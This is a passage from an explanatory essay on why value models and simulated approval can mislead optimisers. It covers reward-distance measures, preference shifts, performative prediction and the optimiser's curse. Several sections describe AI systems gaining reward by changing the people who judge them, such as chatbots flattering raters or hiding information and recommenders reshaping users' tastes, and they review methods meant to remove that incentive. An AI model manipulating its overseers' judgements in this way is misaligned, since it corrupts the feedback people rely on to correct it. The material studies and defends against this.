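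The recovery depends on people choosing less consistently when two options are closer in value. If they choose X over Y 95 per cent of the time rather than 60 per cent, the engineer learns that the gap between X and Y is large. Perfectly consistent subscribers would always choose the discussion over no comments, and no comments over the quarrel. That order fits values of 20, 8 and 0, but it also fits 9, 8 and 0. Opening the comments at equal odds of a discussion or a quarrel would be worth 10 under the first set of values and 4.5 under the second, compared with 8 for no comments, so the order alone does not show whether the gamble is worth taking.

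The publisher can therefore also ask about the gamble at different odds, such as whether subscribers would want comments if a quarrel were 60 per cent likely, or 90 per cent. Skalse and colleagues prove that a full set of preferences between gambles over complete runs determines the reward function except for its scale, a harmless form of shaping, and the rewards for steps that the system can't reach.

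The wording of the question also matters. Knox and colleagues distinguish between judging how good a result was and judging how good the decision was. For example, buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. They suspect that people can judge both, and that training or survey design can push them towards one or the other.

In the comment example, opening the comments at equal odds is the right decision whether a discussion or a quarrel follows. Subscribers who judge decisions would therefore rate the two cases equally, and the value model's mistake would stay hidden. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited judgements of decision quality identify a reward function whose optimal policies are correct, whereas judgements based on the sum of rewards can fail to do so in several settings. But a measure of decision quality comes from Q, so it has the same ambiguity that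 Skalse and colleagues found, and can recover the right policy for today's odds but the wrong one for next month's. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a task with no element of chance, so their data don't show which kind of judgement people would make about the comments.

The judge should therefore see each possible outcome separately and be told to rate the outcome, not the choice that led to it. Nobody can do this for every possible outcome of a month of 600 articles. The publisher could start with the outcomes whose probability the optimiser is most likely to change, because a correct average today gives the least protection there. A simulated reader can answer far more of these questions than a real one, but it is useful here only if its answers about single outcomes are accurate. A good record of predicting verdicts on whole plans does not show that they are.

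### Measuring the distance between two value models

Another approach is to compare the value model directly with a better one instead of using verdicts. Engineers have usually tested a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. This method passes the system that has B and C the wrong way round, and it can fail a good reward function because the policy's training went badly.

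Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* that subtracting one set of rewards from another does not work either. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand changes its values greatly without changing how it ranks policies. If a reward function's values are tiny, they are close to those of its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders. A useful distance must first remove differences, such as scale, that do not affect the ranking.

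Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), does so in two stages. The first removes shaping by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are situations drawn at random, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. If shaping raises the potential of s, the first term falls and the term −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount. Two reward functions that differ only by shaping therefore end up identical. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a sample of steps, and turns it into a distance:

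D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.22 for a correlation of 0.9, and 1 when the two functions are exact opposites. Computing it doesn't require training a policy.

A small distance comes with a guarantee. If the optimiser follows the best policy for one reward function when the other is the true one, R, its regret is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward function, and K is set so that no step is more than K times as likely under either best policy as it is in the sample. With K and ‖R‖ both equal to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a distance of 0.01 limits the regret to 1.6, compared with a total of 10 from a reward of 1 at every step. If K is 10, the limit rises to 16, which is not much use. Sampling all steps evenly always gives a finite K, but with 1,000 situations and ten actions it could be as high as ten million.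 The guarantee is therefore weakest when the optimiser favours steps that are rare in the sample.

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates rewards for steps that cannot happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function was not trained on anything similar, so its output for these steps may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the dynamics to limit the comparison to steps that are at least roughly possible. In two simulated tasks, one with several moving agents and one with a robotic arm, DARD predicted the performance of the resulting policies much better than EPIC did. Wulfe and colleagues recommend it for physical settings where the dynamics are unlikely to change much between learning and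 deployment.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping, then rescales the two reward functions and measures the distance between them. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, so a small distance rules out a large loss and a large distance means one is possible. They also show that EPIC gives neither bound for regret as they define it, and report that STARC tracked worst-case regret more closely than EPIC or DARD in their experiments.

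But a measure that is exact for one environment can be misleading about the next. In the comment example, with September's equal odds, STARC would correctly give a distance of zero between the value model and the true values, because they differ only by S′-redistribution. The publisher would have to recompute the distance with October's odds to see the problem, so it would need to know in advance what the optimiser would do to the comment section. EPIC ignores the odds and would give a nonzero distance from the start.

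All three measures compare two reward functions, so testing the value model requires the true one. Benchmark designers have the true function because they wrote it, but the publisher does not. If it did, it could give that function to the optimiser and discard the value model. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks.

Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes. The first is an expensive proxy built from a large set of human data. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward function, a value model's distance from the true function is at most its distance from the proxy plus ε, but someone still has to establish ε. The second is to train several value models with different methods or data and see which ones cluster. They argue that a large cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods reached a similar answer. But models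 that all learned from approvals of comment sections at equal odds could easily agree on 10 points for each outcome.

### Preferences or mistakes?

The argument so far relies on the assumption that people's choices follow their values, apart from some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

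Suppose a subscriber opens a crime story every night at eleven. She may enjoy crime stories and be choosing well, she may wish she were asleep but be unable to resist them, or she may have no preference and tap whatever is at the top. With a suitable planner, each of these explanations predicts every tap. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward function and simply produce the observed behaviour.

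One would normally reject such contrived explanations in favour of a simpler one. The main point of the paper is that simplicity does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and compare a realistic account of a person with three degenerate ones:

- the person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the behaviour;
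- the person wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and does it perfectly;
- the person wants to avoid everything she does, and fails perfectly.

Any explanation of the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it. Adding a few lines to a program that generates the behaviour turns it into any of the three accounts, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest possible explanation. A realistic account must include more detail. In one experiment on anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers sway people's judgement, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function in the realistic account gives another explanation of nearly the same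 length, in which the person wants the opposite of everything she seems to want.

Parts of this argument are unproven. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They conjecture that realistic accounts are complex, and their arguments for this are mostly qualitative.

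Still, the argument applies to endorsement, because a verdict is also behaviour. A subscriber might approve a month of news because it is good, because the summary flattered her, or because she approves whatever she is shown last thing at night. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly. With a perfect simulated reader, the publisher would likewise know every verdict the subscriber would give, but would still need some further assumption to infer her values from them.

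People routinely judge one another to be tired, biased or tempted, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people plausibly want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, and they think the way forward is to find a minimal set of them. Some researchers already assume particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer how strong these are along with the person's preferences. The formulas behind most value models also contain the normative assumption that people choose better options more often and make errors at random.

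How much an observer can learn about someone's values depends heavily on which assumption about her choices is right. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a user who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that her average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn her best option by copying her latest choice, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much she values the others. Once she watches only thrillers, her choices don't show whether comedies are nearly as good or far worse. They then assume instead that she continues to choose among the genres, picking better ones more often according to the standard formula, while her estimates improve. In that case, the observer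 can recover the values from how often she picks each genre, provided the observer knows how noisy her choices are and what the values add up to.

Watching people in several environments also narrows the set of possible values. The comment section shows how. Suppose that, at equal odds, a subscriber finds open comments exactly as good as some other feature worth 10 points. When a quarrel is 60 per cent likely, she finds them exactly as good as no comments, worth 8. Each answer gives an equation:

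0.5X + 0.5Y = 10

0.4X + 0.6Y = 8

Both answers are needed to reach the only solution, X = 20 and Y = 0, which are the true values.

This works on the assumption that she treats the odds as stated. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observing people in enough environments can resolve the usual ambiguity, in which many reward functions fit the choices of someone who chooses well. They deny that it resolves the ambiguity between preferences and irrationality. A subscriber who treats a 50 per cent chance of a quarrel as 60 per cent, and a 60 per cent chance as 80 per cent, would give the same two answers if the discussion were worth 16 to her and the quarrel 6. With a quarrel 90 per cent likely, open comments would then be worth 7 points instead of 2. The publisher could measure how she handles odds by offering her small bets for money, but it would have to assume that she treats the chance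 of a quarrel the same way.

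## Does approval still mean the same once the optimiser changes people and their surroundings?

In the comment-section example, the optimiser made quarrels more common but did not change the subscriber's opinion of them. A month of crime stories could also change her opinion of quarrels, the police or the feed itself. The verdict the publisher predicted in September would then be based on different views from those she holds when she has to live with the plan.

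### Habits learned under the old editors

Macroeconomists met this problem when they used relations estimated from past data to forecast the effects of a new policy. In 1976 Robert Lucas objected that people choose their behaviour partly in response to the policy in force, so such a relation can break when the policy changes. The usual illustration of this *Lucas critique* is the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. If a government accepts more inflation in order to create jobs, workers come to expect the inflation and ask for higher wages in advance, so most of the extra jobs fail to appear.

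A value model can fail in the same way. Suppose the publisher's old editors marked one story in a hundred as urgent, and readers opened nine out of ten of those. A value model fitted to these data gives the label a high score, so the optimiser puts it on every third story. Within a few weeks readers ignore it. They still want to know when something needs their attention, but the label is no longer a reliable sign of that. The value model had learned how readers responded to the label under the old editors, and that response made sense only while those editors chose which stories to mark.

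A policy-invariant relation would have to hold under both the old editors and the optimiser. Here it would combine how much a reader wants urgent news with how she learns what a label means. The publisher could then work out how she would respond to a label on one story in a hundred or on one in three. The Danish car-tax simulation takes the same approach. It assumes that buyers have the same tastes at every tax rate and derives their purchases from those tastes.

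The recipe needs a stable foundation, and for a news feed, people's tastes may not be stable enough. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how preferences change and sorts them into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. All four change over time, partly through people's own choices. After choosing between two options, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

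Abstract values are the most promising candidates for a fixed layer, because they persist over long periods and across societies. But Kanwal and Tran note that these values shape choices without determining them. A subscriber who cares about security might want more crime coverage so that she can take precautions, or less so that she can sleep. Her abstract values are therefore the least useful of her preferences for predicting whether she would approve of a month of news, even though they are the most likely to survive a change of policy.

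### A forecast that moves its own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when a model changes the data it predicts. For example, a bank judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The paper calls such a prediction *performative*.

Suppose readers rate crime stories on a scale from 0 to 100. When the publisher uses a model that predicts an average rating of θ, the optimiser runs more crime stories the higher θ is, and readers acquire some taste for them. Their average rating becomes

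10 + 0.5θ

Before the publisher uses any model, the average rating is 10, so a model that predicts 10 passes every test on held-out September ratings. After deployment the average rises to 15, and the model is wrong by 5. The publisher refits it to the new ratings, and the average moves again.

| Prediction in use | Average rating afterwards | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
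| 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

Each refit halves the error, and the process settles at 20 because that is the only number equal to 10 plus half of itself. A larger sample in September would not have helped, because the ratings did not reflect the 0.5 until the publisher used a model.

Refitting does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β measures how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to the data. For the squared error of a single average, γ/β is 1, so a response of 0.5 is safe. If readers responded with 10 + 1.2θ, the predictions would go from 10 to 22 to 36.4 to 53.7 and on to the end of the scale. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever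 it predicts less. Refitting then alternates for ever between predicting 0 and predicting 1, as it might with readers who tire of whatever they are given and start to miss the alternative.

A model that refitting leaves unchanged is *performatively stable*. At 20, the publisher's model is exactly right about its readers. A simulated reader fitted to the same ratings would agree with it, and a survey of real readers would confirm both. None of this shows whether readers are better off rating crime stories at 20 than at 10.

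Stability does not even guarantee the best forecasts. To compare models fairly, Perdomo and colleagues define the *performative risk*, the average loss of a model on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using the model θ. "Performative Prediction" gives the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2θ and the model forecasts 0.5 + θ. The stable model has θ = 0.125. It forecasts 62.5 per cent, and heads comes up 62.5 per cent of the time. The model with the lowest performative risk, which is the average error on the data that results from its own use, has θ = 0.167. It forecasts 66.7 per cent when the true figure is 63.3, yet its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.2333 against 0.2344. The exaggerated forecast moves the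 coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict. The difference is tiny here, but a system trained to predict people accurately can gain in the same way by making them more predictable.

The gap can also be arbitrarily large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the only stable model can be the worst one available. Its construction can be applied to the feed. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight the publisher gives to long local investigations. Readers' interest in them grows with exposure and equals 0.75w. The publisher gains the weight times the interest, minus a penalty of w²/2.

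At full weight the interest is 0.75 and the gain is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. When the publisher refits, it treats the interest as fixed at 0.75 and lowers the weight to 0.75 to save on costs. Readers then see fewer investigations, their interest falls to 0.56, and the gain drops to 0.14. The next refit cuts the weight to 0.56. Each refit is the best response to readers' interest that month, but repeated refits move the weight towards zero, where the gain is zero, the lowest value possible. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which people hear their ideas confirmed without learning whether they make sense outside it.

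Their remedy is to estimate how the data respond to the model and choose the model with that response in mind. Much of the other work aims at stability. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a variant of refitting that prevents large jumps between rounds and another that protects underrepresented groups. Both may be sensible for a publisher that refits anyway, but approaching the same stable point more slowly does not change the final model.

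Estimating the response means finding the 0.5, which requires data from more than one policy. If the relation is a straight line, ratings of 10 with no model and 15 with a prediction of 10 are enough. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same data, which makes D(θ) itself a policy-invariant relation. This assumption may not hold for people. In the experiment on X, some effects of the algorithm seemed to outlast it. If a taste for crime stories similarly persists, the publisher could bring back the old feed in November and still not see the average return to 10.

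### Whose verdict should count?

Even if the publisher could forecast every change in its readers perfectly, it would still have to decide which version of a reader to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. The usual model of a decision problem has situations, actions, the probabilities that one situation follows another, and a single reward function. The paper adds the person's *cognitive state*, m, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, Rₘ(s, a, s′), and an action can change m as well as the situation.

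Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a system that chooses whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100, but would rate it at +100 once he believed them. No policy is best by both ratings, and they call such a case *normatively ambiguous*.

The subscriber's case works the same way. Say that one crime-heavy month turns her from the September reader into the changed reader, and that the two would score a month as follows:

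| | Ordinary month | Crime-heavy month |
|---|---|---|
| September reader | 2 | −3 |
| Changed reader | 1 | 5 |

Over three months, the September reader gives the ordinary feed 6 points and the crime-heavy feed −9. If she instead scores each month at the time, the ordinary feed still gets 6, but the crime-heavy feed gets −3 + 5 + 5 = 7 and wins. If the reader at the end scores all three months, the crime-heavy feed wins 15 to 6. Each total accurately reflects what a subscriber thinks.

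Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose evaluation counts, and find a flaw in every one.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to turn people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for everything | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influence pays even sooner |
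| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in her first views and leave her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on that, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, provided the system does not alter how she develops | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
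| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

Scoring by the initial person can still lead a system to change that person, even though it seems to have no reason to change someone whose later opinions it ignores. The paper gives the example of Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that scores everything by Derek's present ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, although Derek the poet rates each step at −10. The system changes him into someone who rejects the plan, solely because it serves the ambition he had when he approved it.

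The last rule in the table first requires every version of the person to rate a plan at least as highly as having no system. It then rules out any plan if another acceptable plan is better for some version and no worse for the rest. If the ordinary feed is what the reader would get without the optimiser, the crime-heavy months fail, because the September reader scores them −9 and the ordinary feed 6. A plan that adds one careful article a week about local crime figures might score 3 a month with the September reader and 2 with the changed reader. It would then pass, because it beats the ordinary feed on both readers' scales. How often such plans exist is an empirical question, and there are none in the Bob example.

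Carroll and colleagues connect these rules to systems in use. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning resemble the first rule, because they add up clicks as people make them. The usual training of chatbots resembles the second, because raters compare answers after reading them, and an answer can win by flattering the rater or hiding information. The examples behind the table are tiny and use invented rewards, so they show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume full knowledge of how the person changes, and even with that knowledge, the different versions of her would still disagree.

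The publisher has to choose which reader to simulate, and there are at least three candidates. The September reader would reject the crime-heavy month because it is grim and repetitive. The changed reader would approve it because the town now seems dangerous to her. An idealised reader, who knows the crime figures and has had time to think, might side with either. She may think the coverage was overdue if burglaries have doubled, or that it frightened people for nothing if they have been flat for ten years.

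The idealised reader seems to be the best judge of the three, since her verdict depends on whether the town is in fact dangerous. But Carroll and colleagues count coherent extrapolated volition as a case of the privileged rule, and their difficulty with that rule applies to her too. We would have to decide whether she should know what it is like to have done the month's reading. If she does, her judgement includes the experience that may have distorted the changed reader's, and if she doesn't, she has only a description to go on.

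Simulations of the three readers also differ in when, if ever, the publisher can check them. It can compare a simulated September reader with real subscribers today, but it can check a simulated changed reader only after somebody has lived through the plan. It can never check a simulated idealised reader, because no such person will exist to give a verdict that could be compared with the prediction.

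### A judge from 1800

Letting the September reader decide gives people a veto over what they might become. To test this idea, Yudkowsky imagines showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad to see that slavery had ended. Others would be appalled that the federal government had imposed this on the states. He thinks most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. A Last Judge appointed in 1800 could well have stopped that future from happening. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, because it would have improved on the present.

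A judge from 2000 raises the opposite worry. She grew up in the world she is judging, and people tend to find their own world normal. She would probably approve of it if it were better than the world of 1800, but she might also approve if it were worse. The changed subscriber is in the same position after a single month. If she would have come to like the crime coverage whether or not it was any good, the publisher can't learn anything about its quality from her approval.

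Yet a later approval can also be better informed. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model, the thriller fan's preferences are fixed and she is only finding out what they are. Her October verdicts differ from her September ones because she knows more, so the October verdicts should count. The subscriber's new ratings could have the same explanation. Perhaps she would always have valued crime coverage but had never read enough of it to know.

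Carroll and colleagues point out that changing only the story in an example, while keeping all the rewards and probabilities, can reverse people's sense of whether the influence was acceptable. We therefore can't tell from the numbers alone which story is right. For instance, the table of the two readers could be about explanations of the council's budget instead of crime. The subscriber would find the first month dull and rate it at −3. By the second, she would follow the arguments and rate it at 5. Most people would say that the publisher had done her a favour.

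The two cases differ in how the change came about. The budget articles presumably left her better able to judge the council, while the crime stories left her with a false picture of her town. Kanwal and Tran propose judging systems by how they bring about such changes. Among other things, they want changes in people's preferences to rest on sound information, to survive the person's own reflection, and to stay within limits that prevent manipulation. They observe that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose, and that doctors distinguish a patient's autonomous wishes from those formed under coercion or illness. These are useful precedents, but requiring a change to survive reflection brings back the choice between relying on the person's reflection before the change and relying on it afterwards.

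Yudkowsky's partial answer is to treat objections and approvals differently. He thinks our far more developed future selves should have a strong power to warn us that we will regret something, but that their positive instructions should meet a much higher standard if we cannot understand the reasons. For the feed, a predicted objection from either the changed reader or the idealised one would be a reason to stop, but predicted approval from the changed reader would not be enough to override the September reader's objection. This protects people from being talked into things, but it also means the 1800 judge keeps her veto.

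### Forecasting the changed reader

The publisher needs a model of how readers change in order to consult a changed reader in advance. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built one for simulated users. Each user had a preference vector u, each item had a vector x, and the item's value to the user was uᵀx. The recommender offered a list, the user picked from it, and the experience could alter u. A neural network learned from records of past lists and choices to predict a user's next preferences. It could then use each prediction as input to the next, and so estimate how the same users' preferences would change under a recommender that had not yet been deployed.

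They also needed a standard for which changes to worry about. As a baseline they took the preferences that a user would develop with a random recommender, which they call *natural preference shifts*. They then measured how far a recommender departs from the baseline with

D = Σₜ E[xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀuₜ(natural)]

The first term is the value of the chosen items to the user after the recommender has changed her. The second is the value the same items would have had to her if it hadn't. A large positive D means people like what they are getting mainly because the system has changed them.

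In these simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pulled users' preferences towards a single spot. A recommender that looked only at the next click had the same effect, but a weaker one. Without a recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. Carroll and colleagues point out that the usual measures of engagement do not capture such changes. A system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well as long as she stayed engaged.

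On their measure, the long-term recommender did 35 per cent worse than the one optimised only for the next click, which did 40 per cent worse than one trained with a penalty on D. The penalised recommender still produced engagement. The learned user model predicted users' preferences almost as well as the true rules would have.

The last result is only partly encouraging, because the true rules were simple and came from an economic model of how people choose their preferences. Carroll and colleagues also assumed that they knew how users choose items given their preferences. Their network has to predict responses to sequences of articles that no past feed produced, so the Lucas critique applies. They hope that records from many different past policies would make this possible, but a publisher with one editorial line in its archive does not have such records. The baseline also treats every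 departure from natural shifts as suspect, so it would penalise the budget articles along with the crime stories.

Evidence from people is less clear. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues said that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The 2026 report on X's algorithm provides one measurement, from a randomised experiment with real users, in which the algorithm had a small effect on political views. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which software agents in a network only encouraged particular pairs of people to cooperate, and cooperation rose overall. Such studies show that software can change attitudes and behaviour. To test the publisher's problem directly, an experimenter would have to record people's verdicts on a plan, carry it out for a random subset of them, and then ask everyone about the same plan again. The difference between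 the groups would measure how much the plan had shifted people's verdicts. Comparing each group's answers with the simulated reader's would show whether the simulation had predicted that shift.

### Taking away the reason to change the judge

Other researchers try to ensure that the system gains nothing by changing anyone. The simplest way is to make it plan less far ahead. In the example with the two readers, a system that adds up her scores as she gives them chooses the ordinary feed when it plans for one month (2 against −3) or two (4 against 2). It chooses the crime-heavy feed only when it plans for three. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for permanent, predictable changes. A system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than it could ever get from the unchanged person.

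A short horizon removes that incentive but leaves others. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately, while readers lose trust later, so a system that optimises only for the next click doesn't account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method from 2025, tries to get foresight from an overseer. Training rewards the system for each step separately, so it gets no credit for the step's later effects. But part of the reward is the overseer's judgement, made at the time, of whether the step is good for the future. In the feed, an editor would look at each day's twenty articles and judge whether they were a good start to the month, and the system would learn to satisfy the editor. It would not learn that frightening people in September raises their ratings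 in October, because October's ratings play no part in September's reward. However, the system would also miss good strategies whose point the editor cannot see in advance, so the method depends on the editor's foresight. If the publisher replaces the editor with a simulated reader, MONA becomes a way of training on simulated endorsement and has the same problems.

*Decoupled approval* deals with actions that affect the verdict. The system draws two plans independently, carries out one, and asks for a verdict on the other. Suppose a flattering front page adds 3 points to every verdict a reader gives that day. Under ordinary feedback, the flattering plan gets those points and the system learns to flatter. With decoupling, they go to whichever plan the reader is asked about. Since all plans benefit alike, their ranking doesn't change and the extra points don't favour flattery. This works less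 well when the influence favours particular plans. If a day of crime stories makes readers keener only on crime stories, verdicts on crime-heavy plans will rise even with decoupling. Readers also have to assess plans that nobody has carried out, so the publisher loses the evidence of what a plan did.

In 2020 Armstrong and other colleagues described a stricter condition, *uninfluenceable learning*, in which the system treats people's values as a fact about the world that its actions can reveal but not alter. This can be tested on paper, because it implies that the system can't expect any action to shift its estimate in a particular direction. Suppose the system gives a 30 per cent probability to the claim that subscribers value crime coverage. Showing them a few crime stories might raise this to 50 per cent or lower it to 10, but before the stories run, the average over the possible results,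 weighted by their likelihood, must still be 30 per cent. A system that can choose a feed it expects to raise that average to 80 per cent fails the test, because it can steer its own evidence.

The publisher could come close to this by keeping a random group of readers on the old feed and fitting the value model only to their ratings. Nothing the optimiser did to its own readers would then improve its scores, unless the two groups talked to each other. But the value model would learn nothing from readers who had tried the new feed, including those who found they liked it. The condition also requires the publisher to specify which fact the system should learn. If that fact is what subscribers wanted in September, the result is the initial-reward rule, under which Derek becomes a poet.

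*Path-specific objectives* start from a diagram of causes. The month's articles affect ratings along one path because readers like or dislike them, and along another because they change readers' preferences. Training counts only the first path by scoring each month with the preferences readers would have had without the articles' influence. If those are still September's preferences, the second and third crime-heavy months count as −3 each instead of 5, and the plan's total falls from 7 to −9. The publisher has to estimate preferences that no reader has, which is the same forecasting problem as in the 2022 experiments. Carroll and colleagues treat this method as similar to their natural-shifts rule, with the same weakness.

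A system with no reason to change people can still change them. If September's readers like crime stories slightly more than other news, a completely short-sighted optimiser will run more of them, and by October the readers will have changed. If the publisher then refits the value model, or the simulated reader that approves the plans, to October's ratings, the average will start to rise from 10 towards 20, even though no part of the system gained from the rise.

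## Why can a value model that scores well on ordinary plans fail on the plan an optimiser picks?

Even if reading the feed never changes anyone and only the plans shift, the value model can still mislead the publisher, because the optimiser picks the plan with the highest score. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it.

### The best of a thousand plans

Suppose the software compares 1,000 possible plans for a month. Each plan has a true value v, and the value model gives it a score s = v + e, where e is the model's error. v and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model overrates plans as often as it underrates them, and its scores across all the plans have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the true values, which is high enough to satisfy most publishers.

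The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6. Values and errors account for equal shares of the variation in scores, and for normal variables this means that they also account, on average, for equal shares of any particular score:

E[v given s] = s × Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(e)) = s/2

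The winner's expected true value is therefore 2.3, and the other 2.3 points of its score are error. The model is unbiased across the thousand plans, but it scores the one plan the publisher will carry out at twice its expected true value.

Decision analysts call this failure the *optimiser's curse*. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* adds that the search favours plans whose scores are uncertain. In its example, five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will pick a bad one about nine times in ten.

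When all the scores are equally uncertain, the curse is mild. The winner in the first example is worth 2.3 points more than an average month, and only about 0.95 less than the best of the thousand. The publisher could not choose better with the same scores, because correcting them means halving them all, which leaves their order unchanged. It should, however, expect only half the value the model predicts.

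A second opinion helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a simulated reader also scores the winning plan, with its own errors of standard deviation 1. The search did not select on those errors, so this score averages 2.3 and shows that the first score was too high. If the publisher instead searches for the plan with the highest average of the two scores, the winner is better, with an expected true value of 2.6, but its two scores average 4.0. The search has now selected on the simulated reader's errors too, so the reader's score is no longer an independent check on the winner.

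### Errors with heavy tails

Normal errors are almost never very large. Some models are less well behaved, usually accurate but once in a while wildly wrong. To see what difference this makes, keep the true values as they were and give the errors the probability density

2 / (π(1 + e²)²)

The standard deviation is still 1 and the correlation is still 0.71. But the density of large errors now falls only with the fourth power of their size, whereas a normal density falls faster than any power. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The winners look very different:

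| Plans searched | Winning score, normal errors | Expected true value | Winning score, heavy-tailed errors | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 67 | 0.06 |

(The heavy-tailed columns give the median winning score and the expected true value of a plan with that score.)

A plan can score 67 only if it is extraordinarily good or the model greatly overestimates it. With normally distributed values, a plan that good is practically impossible, while an error that large is only rare, so the error is nearly always the explanation. For a high score s, the expected true value is roughly 4/s, which shrinks towards zero as the software searches more plans and the winning score rises. Some searching helps, since a plan that scores 3 has an expected true value of about 1.5. Beyond that region, each extra plan the software considers makes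 the outcome worse on average, until the publisher would do about as well by picking a month at random.

The publisher can't tell from the correlation whether its model's errors are normal or heavy-tailed, but the largest errors in a test might show which they are. Among 1,000 plans with known true values, about three heavy-tailed errors would be larger than 5 in either direction, while normal errors would be that large less than once in a million plans. It is therefore worth examining the largest errors individually instead of averaging them with the rest, though a test of 1,000 plans is unlikely to include an error as large as the winning plan's in a search of a million.

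### Outside the range of the data

In both examples the errors fall on plans by chance, but a model can also be wrong in a systematic way that doesn't show up on ordinary plans. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The optimiser's curse belongs to the *regressional* kind, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. They consider this kind unavoidable for any inexact measure.

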